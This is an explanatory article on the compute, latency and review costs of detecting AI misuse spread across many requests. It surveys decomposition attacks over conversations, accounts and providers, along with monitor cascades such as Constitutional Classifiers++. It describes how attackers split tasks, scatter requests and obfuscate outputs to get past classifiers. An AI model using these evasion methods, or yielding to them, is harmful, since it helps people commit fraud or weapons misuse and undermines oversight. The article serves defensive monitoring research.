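# Compute cost and latency of monitoring for AI misuse spread over many requests

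## What misuse split across requests looks like to a monitor

Companies that serve large language models forbid uses such as fraud, breaking into computer systems and building weapons. They train the models to refuse such requests and also run monitors, which are separate systems that read traffic and score it for misuse. The simplest monitor scores each exchange (one user message and the model's reply) separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. This is adequate when the harm shows in a single exchange, but it can miss decomposition, the splitting of a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable alone.

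*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks a model how to scam the elderly. The model will probably refuse. The same person could instead ask which scams commonly target the elderly, how to gain someone's trust, and how to express empathy. A care worker or a bank's fraud team might ask any of these questions. Combining the answers gives the person part of what the model refused to provide, and the person does this outside the monitored system.

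Each such request is a fragment, and a campaign is all the fragments that serve one harmful goal, wherever the person sent them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines the structure by two conditions: the requests together are enough to accomplish the harmful goal, and no single request is. So a monitor that reads one fragment and classifies it as harmless has made no mistake given the evidence it had.

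*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) described "Mosaic Prompts", in which a user requests permissible outputs in independent contexts and assembles them into an impermissible one. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov and colleagues, first circulated in 2024) turned this into a formal threat model that measures an attacker's success by the forbidden knowledge gained over many answers. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) extended the idea to people who combine several models.

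Fragments of a harmful request can look harmless enough that language models rarely refuse them. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral-sounding questions, then put the questions to eight language models. The models refused outright about 3% of the time and partly refused another 7%. GPT-5.2 refused at least partly in about a fifth of cases, more often than most of the models, though a partial refusal can still leave useful material in the answer.

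Separate classifiers do somewhat better than chance. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, on fragments of biology questions that leading models refuse and fragments of biology questions that they answer. Llama Guard 3 gave the fragment from a refused question the higher score 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On jailbreaks (prompts worded to talk a model out of refusing), the figure was 71%. Further training on exactly these attacks, which favoured the defender, raised the figures to 76% for fragments and 89% for jailbreaks, so fragments remained harder to detect. The test is hard because both sets of fragments are about biology, while most everyday traffic isn't.

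### Four ways to spread a campaign

What a monitor would have to read together depends on where the fragments went.

The fragments of a harmful request may all be in one conversation. Pramod and colleagues assembled 582 such conversations, with three to thirteen fragments each and a median of seven. In a harder version, they put a harmless request into about half of the gaps between fragments. All the evidence is in one transcript, which the served model also has. The difficulty is how much the monitor has to read, because a verdict on the seventh fragment is worth little without the six before it.

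A person can also open a new conversation for each fragment while staying on one account. The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used separate sessions in this way. The model then sees none of the earlier fragments. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how this affects refusals by giving nine models the same two harmful tasks, already split into parts. The attack succeeded in 18.7% of runs when all the parts were in one prompt, 26% when they were sent one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part had a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 showed no meaningful rise, and the test covered only two tasks, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular model.

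In a 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues, an attacker tried to get GPT-5 to answer fifty multiple-choice biology questions chosen because leading models refuse them. The attacker got the right answer 1.3% of the time by asking directly and about 50% of the time by splitting each question into smaller ones. The smaller questions all come from one account, but to detect the misuse, the provider must have kept them and must pick them out from everything else the account asked. Detection in the benchmark got worse as the harmful share of a user's requests fell.

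When the fragments are spread over several accounts, a monitor can't use the account name to link them either. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor that judges one context at a time on hacking exercises, which they treated as misuse. At modest false alarm rates, it caught nearly every campaign that stayed in one context but only about 20% of those distributed over separate accounts. The monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model by current standards. A stronger model might notice more in each piece, but it would still judge each piece separately.

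*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "linkable group", a set of requests that the service can tie together through accounts, timing or other records, from an "access coalition", whoever receives the answers and can combine them. One attacker may control many linkable groups, and a single group may include requests from several unrelated people, as with a shared office account. Stateful monitors, which store information about earlier requests, depend on linking, which means deciding that requests from different sessions or accounts belong together.

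Last, the fragments may go to several providers. One of these can be the attacker's own computer running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Jones and colleagues studied this division of labour, in which a capable, well-guarded model does the hard but innocent part and a weaker, unguarded one does the easy but malicious part. In a test where the goal was working code with a deliberately planted security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, and neither managed more than about 3% alone. That was the largest gain of any pair. Mistral 7B rose from 24% alone to 50% with help. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the provider of the capable model still receives only the innocent requests.

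Real campaigns can mix these patterns. In the first three, one provider's traffic contains every fragment, and the problem is to read, store and connect the right ones at an acceptable cost.

### How providers count compute and delay

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that average roughly three-quarters of an English word. Compute scales with them. For each token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations (a multiplication and an addition) per active parameter. Parameters are the learned numbers that make up the model. The active ones are those it uses for a given token, which in many large models is only a fraction of the total. As a formula:

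operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion active parameters thus performs about 200 billion operations per token, or 200 trillion for an exchange of 1,000 tokens. The rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text and is not negligible in very long conversations.

Serving an exchange has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the user's message and everything before it, handling many tokens in parallel. In decoding, it generates the reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on the last. Both phases need about the same arithmetic per token, but decoding uses the hardware less efficiently because the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again at every step. Providers reduce this inefficiency by decoding replies for many users in the same batch. A monitor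 that only reads text and outputs a score does nearly all its computation in prefill. A judge, meaning a large language model that reads selected traffic and reasons in writing about whether it is misuse, also needs substantial decoding.

As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache, which it uses to process later tokens. If the provider keeps this cache between messages, the model needs to prefill only the new message. Otherwise, it must prefill the whole conversation again. The cache works only with the model that produced it, so a monitor built on a different model must process the conversation separately, and it needs memory for its own cache to avoid reprocessing earlier messages.

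Users experience compute as delay. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and seeing the start of the reply, including prefill and any check that must finish first. Sun and colleagues point out that a check on the request alone can run during prefill and reject the request without adding noticeable delay. A check that needs the generated text must either delay the reply or let the user see the start of it, which can't be withdrawn afterwards.

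Providers describe delay (latency) by percentiles. Half of all requests are faster than the median, and one in a hundred is slower than the 99th percentile. Either figure can change without the other. If a monitor sends 1% of requests to a second check that takes two seconds, the median doesn't change and the average rises by only 20 milliseconds, but those requests take two seconds longer. Any design that reserves its slow step for a few requests will look good at the median, so the 99th percentile and above are better measures of the delay it adds.

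### A reference provider

Calculating total costs from these figures requires a volume of traffic, and there is little public data on misuse. Lee (2026) notes in *Inference-Layer Security* that no public labelled dataset of adversarial use of language models exists, and instead uses a hypothetical company and simulated users. The worked examples from here on also use an invented provider, called the reference provider, with round figures chosen for easy arithmetic.

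| Quantity | Reference provider, per day (invented) |
|---|---|
| Exchanges | 100 million |
| Conversations | 10 million, averaging ten exchanges |
| Tokens | 100 billion, at 1,000 per exchange |
| Active accounts | 10 million |
| Campaigns | 100, of 20 fragments each |
| Harmful fragments | 2,000, or 1 in 50,000 exchanges |

The number of campaigns is the least certain entry. If there were ten times as many, the harmful share would be 1 in 5,000, and most of the difficulties below would shrink tenfold but remain. Twenty fragments per campaign is a somewhat generous assumption because it gives a monitor more chances to detect the campaign than the three to thirteen fragments in the conversations of Pramod and colleagues.

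### Recall, false positives and base rates

Three quantities describe how well a monitor does on such traffic. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, and it belongs to the traffic, whatever the monitor. Together they determine what fraction of alarms are real:

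real alarms / all alarms = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

where r is recall, f the false positive rate and b the base rate.

A monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, both per exchange, would look respectable in many results tables. At the reference provider, it would catch 1,600 of the day's 2,000 fragments but also flag about a million harmless exchanges, so roughly one alarm in 626 would be real. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0016%, or one harmless exchange in 62,500.

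Test sets rarely resemble this traffic. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the real world but common in a benchmark built to study it, so they report recall at a fixed false positive rate and avoid measures that shift with the base rate. They let monitors flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, which is sensible for comparing monitors but would mean up to a million flagged conversations a day at the reference provider. In the distributed-attack study, Brown and colleagues came closer to real traffic by mixing in 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. If each fragment at the reference provider were in its own conversation, harmful conversations would be 1 in 5,000, still about fifty times rarer than in the mixture with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one.

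A false positive rate of 1% per exchange is far worse than 1% per conversation. If errors were independent, a conversation of ten harmless exchanges would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of triggering at least one flag, and an account with ten such exchanges a day would have only about a 5% chance of getting through a month unflagged. Real errors cluster because the same people keep asking about the same things, so the true chance of a flag would be lower in both cases. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how much the errors cluster.

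The effect on recall favours the defender. A monitor that catches each fragment with 5% probability will, again assuming independence, catch at least one of a campaign's twenty fragments 64% of the time. Brown and colleagues score campaigns this way in their distributed-attack study, counting a campaign as caught if one harmful request is denied. This score treats a catch at the nineteenth fragment the same as a catch at the first, although by the nineteenth the attacker has most of the answers, so they also measure how many harmful steps go by before the first denial.

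The base rate also changes with the unit. If every campaign keeps to one account, 100 of the reference provider's 10 million accounts are harmful on a given day, or 1 in 100,000. If every fragment comes from a different account, 2,000 accounts are harmful, twenty times as many, but each is less conspicuous because it sends only one fragment instead of an average of 20.

A provider can improve detection by using more compute, delaying answers longer or accepting more false alarms, but it has limited room for all three. Each monitor that reads all the traffic processes 100 billion tokens a day, and more if it rereads earlier exchanges. Some users have to wait for any check that can stop an answer in time. If a person spent two minutes on each of the million false alarms that the 1% monitor raises a day, the reference provider would need over 4,000 reviewers working eight-hour days to find 1,600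 fragments, most of which would look harmless to the reviewers too.

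## Monitoring cost as a share of serving cost

Monitoring overhead is the compute that a provider spends on monitoring, as a share of the compute it spends on serving the model. Both follow the rule of two operations per active parameter per token, so the twos cancel:

overhead ≈ (monitor's active parameters / served model's active parameters) × (tokens the monitor reads / tokens served) × share of traffic covered

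The token ratio is calculated only over the covered traffic, so that coverage isn't counted twice. Suppose the reference provider's model has 100 billion active parameters, and a monitor with 4 billion reads every exchange once. The overhead is 4/100 × 1 × 1, or 4%. Serving takes about 2 × 10^22 operations a day, and the monitor takes about 8 × 10^20.

The same monitor on a tenth of the traffic would cost 0.4%. A monitor as large as the served model, run on all traffic, would cost 100%. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost. The token ratio tends to push costs up, since a monitor that rereads a conversation at every new message processes far more text than the user and the model wrote. Instructions also add tokens, so a judge that reads a 1,000-token policy before each 1,000-token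 exchange processes twice as much text, unless the provider caches the policy.

### Why the formula is rough

The formula treats all tokens alike, but reading a token is cheaper than generating one, and the served model does a lot of generating. Pramod and colleagues therefore price the two separately:

monitoring cost = (price per token read × tokens read) + (price per token written × tokens written × samples)

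The provider averages repeated runs of the same judgement, called samples, to get a steadier score. Pramod and colleagues took five samples per score for most of their prompted monitors.

The correction can raise or lower the estimated overhead. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 tokens in each of the reference provider's exchanges are generated, and generating a token costs five times as much as reading one. Serving an exchange then costs as much as reading 2,200 tokens (700 + 5 × 300). The 4-billion-parameter monitor reads all 1,000 tokens at a twenty-fifth of the cost per token, so its overhead is 1.8%, less than half of what the formula gives. If the monitor also writes 250 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, the overhead rises to 4.1%. Sampling that reasoning five times raises it to about 13%.

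Allowing 250 tokens for a short explanation is realistic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had models reason before classifying real traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The models wrote an average of 233 tokens to classify an input and 250 to classify an output. Judges that reason at length use many more tokens.

The same traffic averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens per exchange, because the input includes documents and the conversation so far. With so little output, the simple formula is nearly right: at the same five-to-one price ratio, the 4% monitor would cost 3.6% of serving cost. The error is largest for uses where people send short prompts and get long answers.

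An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the served model's internal activations, which the model already computes as it processes text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter monitor needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) gives similar formulas but notes that the probe saves this compute only if it reads activations from the model that is already serving the user. If the provider has to replay the text through another model to obtain them, monitoring also requires the compute for that model's full pass.

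Operation counts leave out the work of copying activations and keeping them in memory, but the available measurements suggest this work is also small. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 probes at once inside a 9-billion-parameter open model and kept 97–98% of its normal throughput. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), capturing one layer's activations in a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay for a single request and 0.067% for a batch of eight, excluding the time to run the probe. Neither test used a commercial provider's hardware or traffic.

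A probe that takes little compute may still not be good enough. The Google researchers found that probes trained on short texts failed to generalize to long ones, which is a serious weakness if the fragments of a campaign are far apart in a long conversation.

### The published figures

Anthropic has published most of the cost figures for misuse monitoring. Sharma and colleagues reported that the first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to serving cost. These monitors were trained on examples that a language model wrote from a list of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic reports an added cost of roughly 1% for the 2026 version, in which a probe screens every exchange and only suspicious ones go to a full classifier. Between the two versions, in 2025, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared probes with standalone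 classifiers of several sizes. Among the classifiers built on models smaller than the served model, the largest needed about 25% as many operations as the served model.

OpenAI uses a judge called Safety Reasoner, which reasons about whether content breaks a written policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. In August 2026, OpenAI put monitoring at "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That figure covers monitoring of OpenAI's own models in internal research, not detection of misuse by users.

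| Source | Figure | Share of what | What the monitoring covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 23.7% | Cost of serving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at list prices | Chemical weapons; separate input and output classifiers |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2025 | About 25% | Operations of the served model | Biological weapons; one classifier, prompts only |
| Anthropic, 2026 | About 1% | Compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
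| OpenAI | Up to 16% | "Total compute" in some launches | Safety reasoning; launches not named |
| The Next Web, on OpenAI | About 20% | Compute of the monitored runs | The models' own behaviour |
| Spanioli and David | 2–3% | Throughput of an open 9B model | 1,000 probes at once, in a test |

The numbers in the table aren't enough to rank the systems by efficiency or to conclude that Anthropic's 2026 system is sixteen times as efficient as OpenAI's.

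The 16% is a share of a total that presumably includes the monitoring itself. If the rest of the total is serving, there are 16 units of monitoring for every 84 of serving, an overhead of 19% by the formula above. If the total also includes training or research, the overhead on serving is higher. The 16% is also a maximum, and OpenAI doesn't give a typical value. It may include image and video generation too, where Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step as the system produces them.

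Monitoring's share of serving cost depends as much on the served model as on the monitor. If the classifiers of Sharma and colleagues monitored the same traffic on a model that cost five times as much to run, their overhead would drop from 23.7% to under 5% with no change in what they catch. Anthropic's 1% is an estimate for Claude Opus 4 traffic, although the company tested the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of serving a model that is less expensive to run than Opus 4. The paper on the 2026 system, by Cunningham and colleagues, gives only relative costs, with the new system's overhead at 3.5% of the previous generation's. That percentage of 23.7% is 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's rounded figure, but the previous generation in that comparison used different classifiers and guarded a different model from those behind the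 23.7% figure.

Sharma and colleagues calculated cost by multiplying token counts by Anthropic's public prices, which include any profit the company makes on each model. Their 23.7% is roughly what one would expect if reading a token with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smaller model behind the classifiers, cost 27% as much as reading one with the served model, again assuming that generating a token costs five times as much as reading one. So the result is largely a ratio of two list prices. Sharma and colleagues also assumed that the classifiers read each complete output once and that the provider had cached the instructions.

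Unlike the earlier figures, the 25% in the 2025 study of low-cost monitors is the relative size of one classifier that the researchers chose to train. None of the monitors in the study was a deployed system. The smaller classifiers, at 9%, 2% and 0.6%, performed worse the smaller they were. A version of the served model with only its last layer retrained performed slightly better than the 25% classifier, and the researchers put its cost at 4.25% for illustration.

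The monitors also look for different harms and differ in recall, and a provider can make any monitor cheaper by letting it miss more cases. A fair ranking would compare monitors on the same harm, traffic and served model, at the same false positive rate and recall. Cunningham and colleagues come close to such a comparison in the 2026 paper, but only for Anthropic's own systems.

Even a few percentage points of monitoring overhead are expensive at scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used press reports of Anthropic's revenue and margin to estimate that the company spent $2.7 billion on inference (running its models for users) in 2025. At that level of spending, each percentage point of overhead would cost about $27 million a year, and an overhead of 23.7% would cost about $640 million.

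### How providers set a monitoring budget

OpenAI describes a monitoring budget that changes over a product's life. When it releases a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and gives Safety Reasoner relatively large amounts of compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns which risks turn up in practice. This makes sense because a provider knows least about how a new model is misused in its first weeks. But if the later adjustment also cuts how much traffic Safety Reasoner checks, a misuse campaign that begins six months after launch will get less monitoring than one that begins in the first week.

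Providers also save by monitoring only a few harm areas. Anthropic's classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google's probe study covers cyberattacks. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content on the topic, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. If 2% of the reference provider's traffic were on the monitored topics, a judge as large as the served model could read all of that traffic once for an overhead of 2%. The judge would not cover fraud and other harms outside the chosen areas, or requests that contribute to a covered harm but look off-topic, such as a question about buying ordinary equipment.

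Covering more harm areas takes more compute if each needs its own monitor. Running five separate 4-billion-parameter monitors on all traffic would add 20% to the reference provider's serving cost, while one monitor trained for all five areas would add 4%. The test with 1,000 probes suggests that using a separate probe for each area would add little compute. Each new area would still bring its own false alarms.

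More compute per verdict doesn't always produce a better verdict. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its open safety judges, which can run at low, medium or high reasoning effort, notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform them. In the company's internal test, a judge had to get several policies right at once. Safety Reasoner did so 52% of the time and the larger open judge 46%.

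The need to limit wrongful refusals often constrains a monitor's design before compute does. Sharma and colleagues' first prototype was very hard to break, but it would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. For the later version, they set limits on false positives in advance, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, they allowed at most half a percentage point of extra false positives on multi-turn queries and a false positive rate of up to 5% on single-turn ones. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, they allowed up to five extra percentage points.

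In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the resulting system refused an extra 0.38%, or about 19 conversations. Refusals rose more noticeably for people asking about chemistry, so the average over all traffic can look acceptable even when refusals frustrate users in one profession.

The 2026 system had a refusal rate of 0.05% in a month of shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real traffic without acting on it. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop, measured against the 0.38%. But in the side-by-side comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop there was about a third. A single large classifier reading everything had a lower rate than either, 0.038%, but used about forty times the compute of the 2026 system. In that comparison, a provider could have reduced wrongful refusals by using more compute. Anthropic chose the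 2026 system, which used less compute and also withstood attacks better in testing.

When people check the flags, their hours limit how many a provider can handle. Pramod and colleagues argue that, in practice, providers set the threshold to keep false alarms within review capacity. They set it using only scores on harmless traffic, which works because nearly all real traffic is harmless.

Some monitors can't meet a tight limit at any threshold. A judge that scores conversations from 1 to 10 may give many harmless ones a 10, and even the strictest threshold flags all of those. One design that Pramod and colleagues tried gave the top score to about a quarter of harmless conversations, so it couldn't meet a limit of 10%, let alone 0.05%.

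### The alarm budget

The number of flags puts a cap on how many can be real, however good the monitor is. If a share b of exchanges is harmful and the monitor flags a share a, then at most b/a of the flags can be real. (If b is larger than a, the cap is 100%.)

Applying the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's 2026 system to the reference provider's 100 million daily exchanges gives 50,000 flags a day. Even if the monitor caught all 2,000 harmful fragments in that traffic, 48,000 of the flags, or 96%, would be false.

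A realistic share is far lower. If the monitor caught 5% of the fragments, 100 of the 50,000 flags (0.2%) would be real. The 2,000 fragments also include every kind of misuse. If a tenth of them concerned the weapons that Anthropic's system covers, at most 0.4% of the flags from a monitor limited to those weapons would be real.

The cost of 50,000 flags a day depends on what the provider does with them. If each flag stops an answer, no reviewer needs to see it, but one account in 200 would lose an answer on a given day, assuming 10 million active accounts and at most one refusal each. If people review the flags at two minutes each, the work takes about 1,670 hours a day, or some 210 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. However, a reviewer has to look through the rest of the account's history to find out whether a flagged exchange belongs to a campaign. At fifteen minutes per flag, the provider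 would need more than 1,500 reviewers.

A provider can also start from its staff and work backwards:

affordable flag rate = reviewers × flags each can check per day / exchanges per day

Fifty reviewers who each check 240 flags a day can handle 12,000, a flag rate of 0.012%. This raises the maximum share of flags that can be real to 17%, but the monitor has to find the harmful fragments with about a quarter as many flags. If each flag takes fifteen minutes to check, the same fifty people can handle only 1,600 a day, which is fewer than the number of harmful fragments, so they couldn't review every fragment even with a perfect monitor. However, confirming a single fragment can be enough to expose a whole campaign.

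Compute is much less of a constraint at this stage. A judge as large as the served model could reread all 50,000 flagged exchanges and add only about 0.05% to overhead. If it also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning on each, the total would still be well under 1%. A provider short of reviewers therefore has good reason to put a strong judge between the first monitor and the human reviewers, as long as the judge can tell a fragment of a misuse attempt from an ordinary question.

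### What providers do not disclose

Anthropic has published more about the cost of misuse monitoring than the other large providers discussed here. However, in their 2025 study of low-compute monitors, Cunningham and colleagues withhold the served model's architecture "for commercial reasons" and use illustrative costs for some of their methods. Sharma and colleagues omit some design details to protect the system from attackers. These reasons are understandable, but without the missing details outsiders can't check the overhead figures or recalculate them for another model.

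OpenAI hasn't said which launches reached 16%, how long spending stayed at that level, or what "total compute" includes. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also didn't disclose what share of all its compute is now covered by its newer monitoring of its own models, so the 20% can't be converted into a company-wide cost.

The published figures omit the number of human reviewers, the time spent on each flag, and the share of flags that turn out to be real misuse. Recall is measured on test attacks because nobody knows how much misuse in real traffic goes unnoticed. None of the overhead figures separates out the cost of storing earlier sessions, searching them, or linking accounts.

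## Cascades from cheap classifiers to expensive judges

Having a large language model read every exchange closely would cost most providers too much, and a cheap classifier on its own either misses a lot of misuse or flags many harmless users. A cascade uses both. The cheap monitor, or screen, scores every exchange. Exchanges that score below a threshold get no further review, and the rest go to a judge or a larger classifier, which decides whether to flag them.

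The expected cost is:

cost = c1 + p × c2

A cascade costs c1 + p × c2, where c1 is the cost of screening all traffic, c2 is what the judge would cost if it read all traffic, and p is the escalation rate, or the share of traffic the screen passes to the judge. Suppose the screen costs 0.1% of serving cost, the judge would cost 20%, and the screen escalates 5.5% of exchanges. The cascade then costs 0.1% + 0.055 × 20% = 1.2% of serving cost. The judge accounts for most of this, so halving the escalation rate would cut the total by about 46%, while making the screen free would cut it by only about 8%. The formula assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length. If they were twice as long, the judge's cost would double and the total would be 2.3%.

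Recall multiplies:

recall = r1 × r2

where r1 is the share of harmful cases that the screen escalates and r2 is the share of those escalated cases that the judge catches. If the screen escalates 90% of harmful exchanges and the judge catches 80% of what it then receives, the cascade catches 72%.

A test in which the judge reads every harmful case doesn't give a reliable r2. Suppose a judge catches 80% of all harmful exchanges, and the screen in front of it escalates 90% of them. If the judge would have missed everything the screen misses, the cascade still catches 80%. If the judge would have caught all of it, the cascade catches only 70%. A provider can't find out which is closer to the truth by measuring the two monitors separately. However good the judge is, the cascade can't catch more than the 90% that the screen escalates.

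False positive rates multiply in the same way, which is the main attraction of the design. A screen that escalates 5.5% of harmless exchanges would be intolerable if each escalation were a refusal. But if the judge flags only one in 110 of those escalated exchanges, the final false positive rate is 0.05%. The provider can therefore set the screen's threshold low and rely on the judge to reject most of the false positives.

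A cascade can be slightly more accurate than its judge alone. Cunningham and colleagues found this at some escalation rates in their 2025 study of low-cost monitors. They attributed it to uncorrelated errors, since the screen removed many harmless prompts that the judge would have flagged and few harmful ones that it would have caught. They doubted that the advantage would hold against a determined attacker, who can avoid the judge by getting a harmful prompt past the weaker screen.

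### Constitutional Classifiers++

Constitutional Classifiers++, a January 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, gives the most detailed public account of a cascade built for a commercial model. The team built the system in three steps and had people attack each version.

They began by changing what the classifier reads. The first generation, by Sharma and colleagues, had one classifier for the user's input and another that read only the model's output. Testers found two ways to get past them. In what Cunningham and colleagues call a reconstruction attack, an attacker hides a harmful request from the input classifier by scattering its parts through a long, harmless text, and the model reassembles them. In an output obfuscation attack, the model's answer gets past the output classifier because it is written in terms that look innocent without the question.

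These attacks also make the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another, both of which combined scattered requests with disguised output. The difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find other versions that reduce performance less.

The replacement is an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. It assesses the prompt first, then reads the reply in batches of tokens as the model generates it. Caching the prompt avoids reprocessing it for every batch. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the previous generation because a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, now read the output as well as the input.

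Cunningham and colleagues compared robustness by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate per attempt fell by about half.

Cunningham and colleagues next added a screen in front of a second-stage classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The screen was a model about a third of that size, and it escalated roughly 10% of traffic. This version cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, with almost the same rate of vulnerabilities. Much of the saving came from the newer second-stage classifier and its more efficient software, which would have cut the cost by a factor of three even without the cascade. The screen accounted for about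 77% of the remaining cost, so any further large saving had to come from a cheaper screen. That share matches the formula, in which the screen adds a third of the larger classifier's cost and the escalated traffic adds a tenth.

### The activation probe as a screen

The cheaper screen in Constitutional Classifiers++ is a linear activation probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

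z_t = W · a_t + b

where a_t is the list of activations at token t, taken from every layer of the model, and W and b are learned. The score z_t is a logit, a number that is high when the probe finds the text likely to be harmful and negative when it finds it likely to be harmless.

A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless text. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, so it has to store only one number between tokens.

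Training labels cover a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on that paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful yet. The researchers instead weighted each token's contribution to the training error in proportion to exp(z_t / τ), where z_t is the probe's score at token t and the constant τ sets how sharply the weighting favours high scores. Tokens with low scores count for very little, so the probe can score the shared opening as harmless with little penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, so training corrects it strongly.

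On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks when it read every layer, and more when it read fewer. It did better than the small language model that had served as the screen and almost as well as the classifier built on Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a reason not to refuse requests based on the probe alone.

A linear probe gives a score without a reason. Spanioli and David built probes from human-readable logical rules, and their complete version reached 95.5% accuracy, though the best conventional probe was more accurate. Accuracy probably matters more than readability in a screen, since a second monitor will check whatever the screen escalates.

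### Combining the probe with the second stage

Most cascades discard the screen's score once the exchange reaches the second stage. Constitutional Classifiers++ keeps it. For an escalated exchange, the final score is:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

A probe score of 6 and a classifier score of −4 would give a final score of 1.5, so a low classifier score doesn't easily clear an exchange with a very high probe score. In the recall formula, r2 is then the recall of this combined score on escalated exchanges, and testing the external classifier alone wouldn't measure it.

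Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier works because they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two ranked attacks less similarly than two external classifiers did. Together they let through fewer attacks than either alone, and fewer than a pair of external classifiers that took more compute to run. Weighting the two equally was close to the best option in that test.

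During the month-long shadow deployment that ended on 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The full system flagged only 0.05% of traffic, so the second stage cleared over 99% of what it received. The full system used 3.5% of the previous generation's compute, more than 40 times less than the exchange classifier, which used 150%.

The cost formula roughly reproduces this figure. If the improved second-stage classifier had read all traffic, its compute cost would have been about 50%, a third of the exchange classifier's 150%. Reading only 5.5% of traffic would reduce that to 2.75%. The remaining 0.75 percentage points might come from the probe or from escalated exchanges being longer than average. By this estimate, newer models and software account for about a factor of three of the 40-fold saving, and the cascade accounts for the rest.

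Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the finished system, making about 198,000 attempts for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. Testers had found one such jailbreak in the first generation's public bounty programme, according to Anthropic.

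One vulnerability is too few for a precise comparison. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and raised the rewards between the two tests, and the systems guarded different models. The cascade without the probe had also passed this test, but expert testers outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

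The tests looked for strategies that make the model answer forbidden questions in detail. A campaign in which every question is acceptable is a different problem, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report how the system performs against harmful tasks split over separate conversations. The low number of vulnerabilities is therefore little evidence of how it would handle such campaigns.

### Cascades at Google and OpenAI

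Google built a cascade to detect cyberattack requests, using a probe that reads only the user's input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes two thresholds for the probe's score. The cascade clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the upper threshold can save little compute. It mainly prevents the language model from changing the probe's result when the score is very high.

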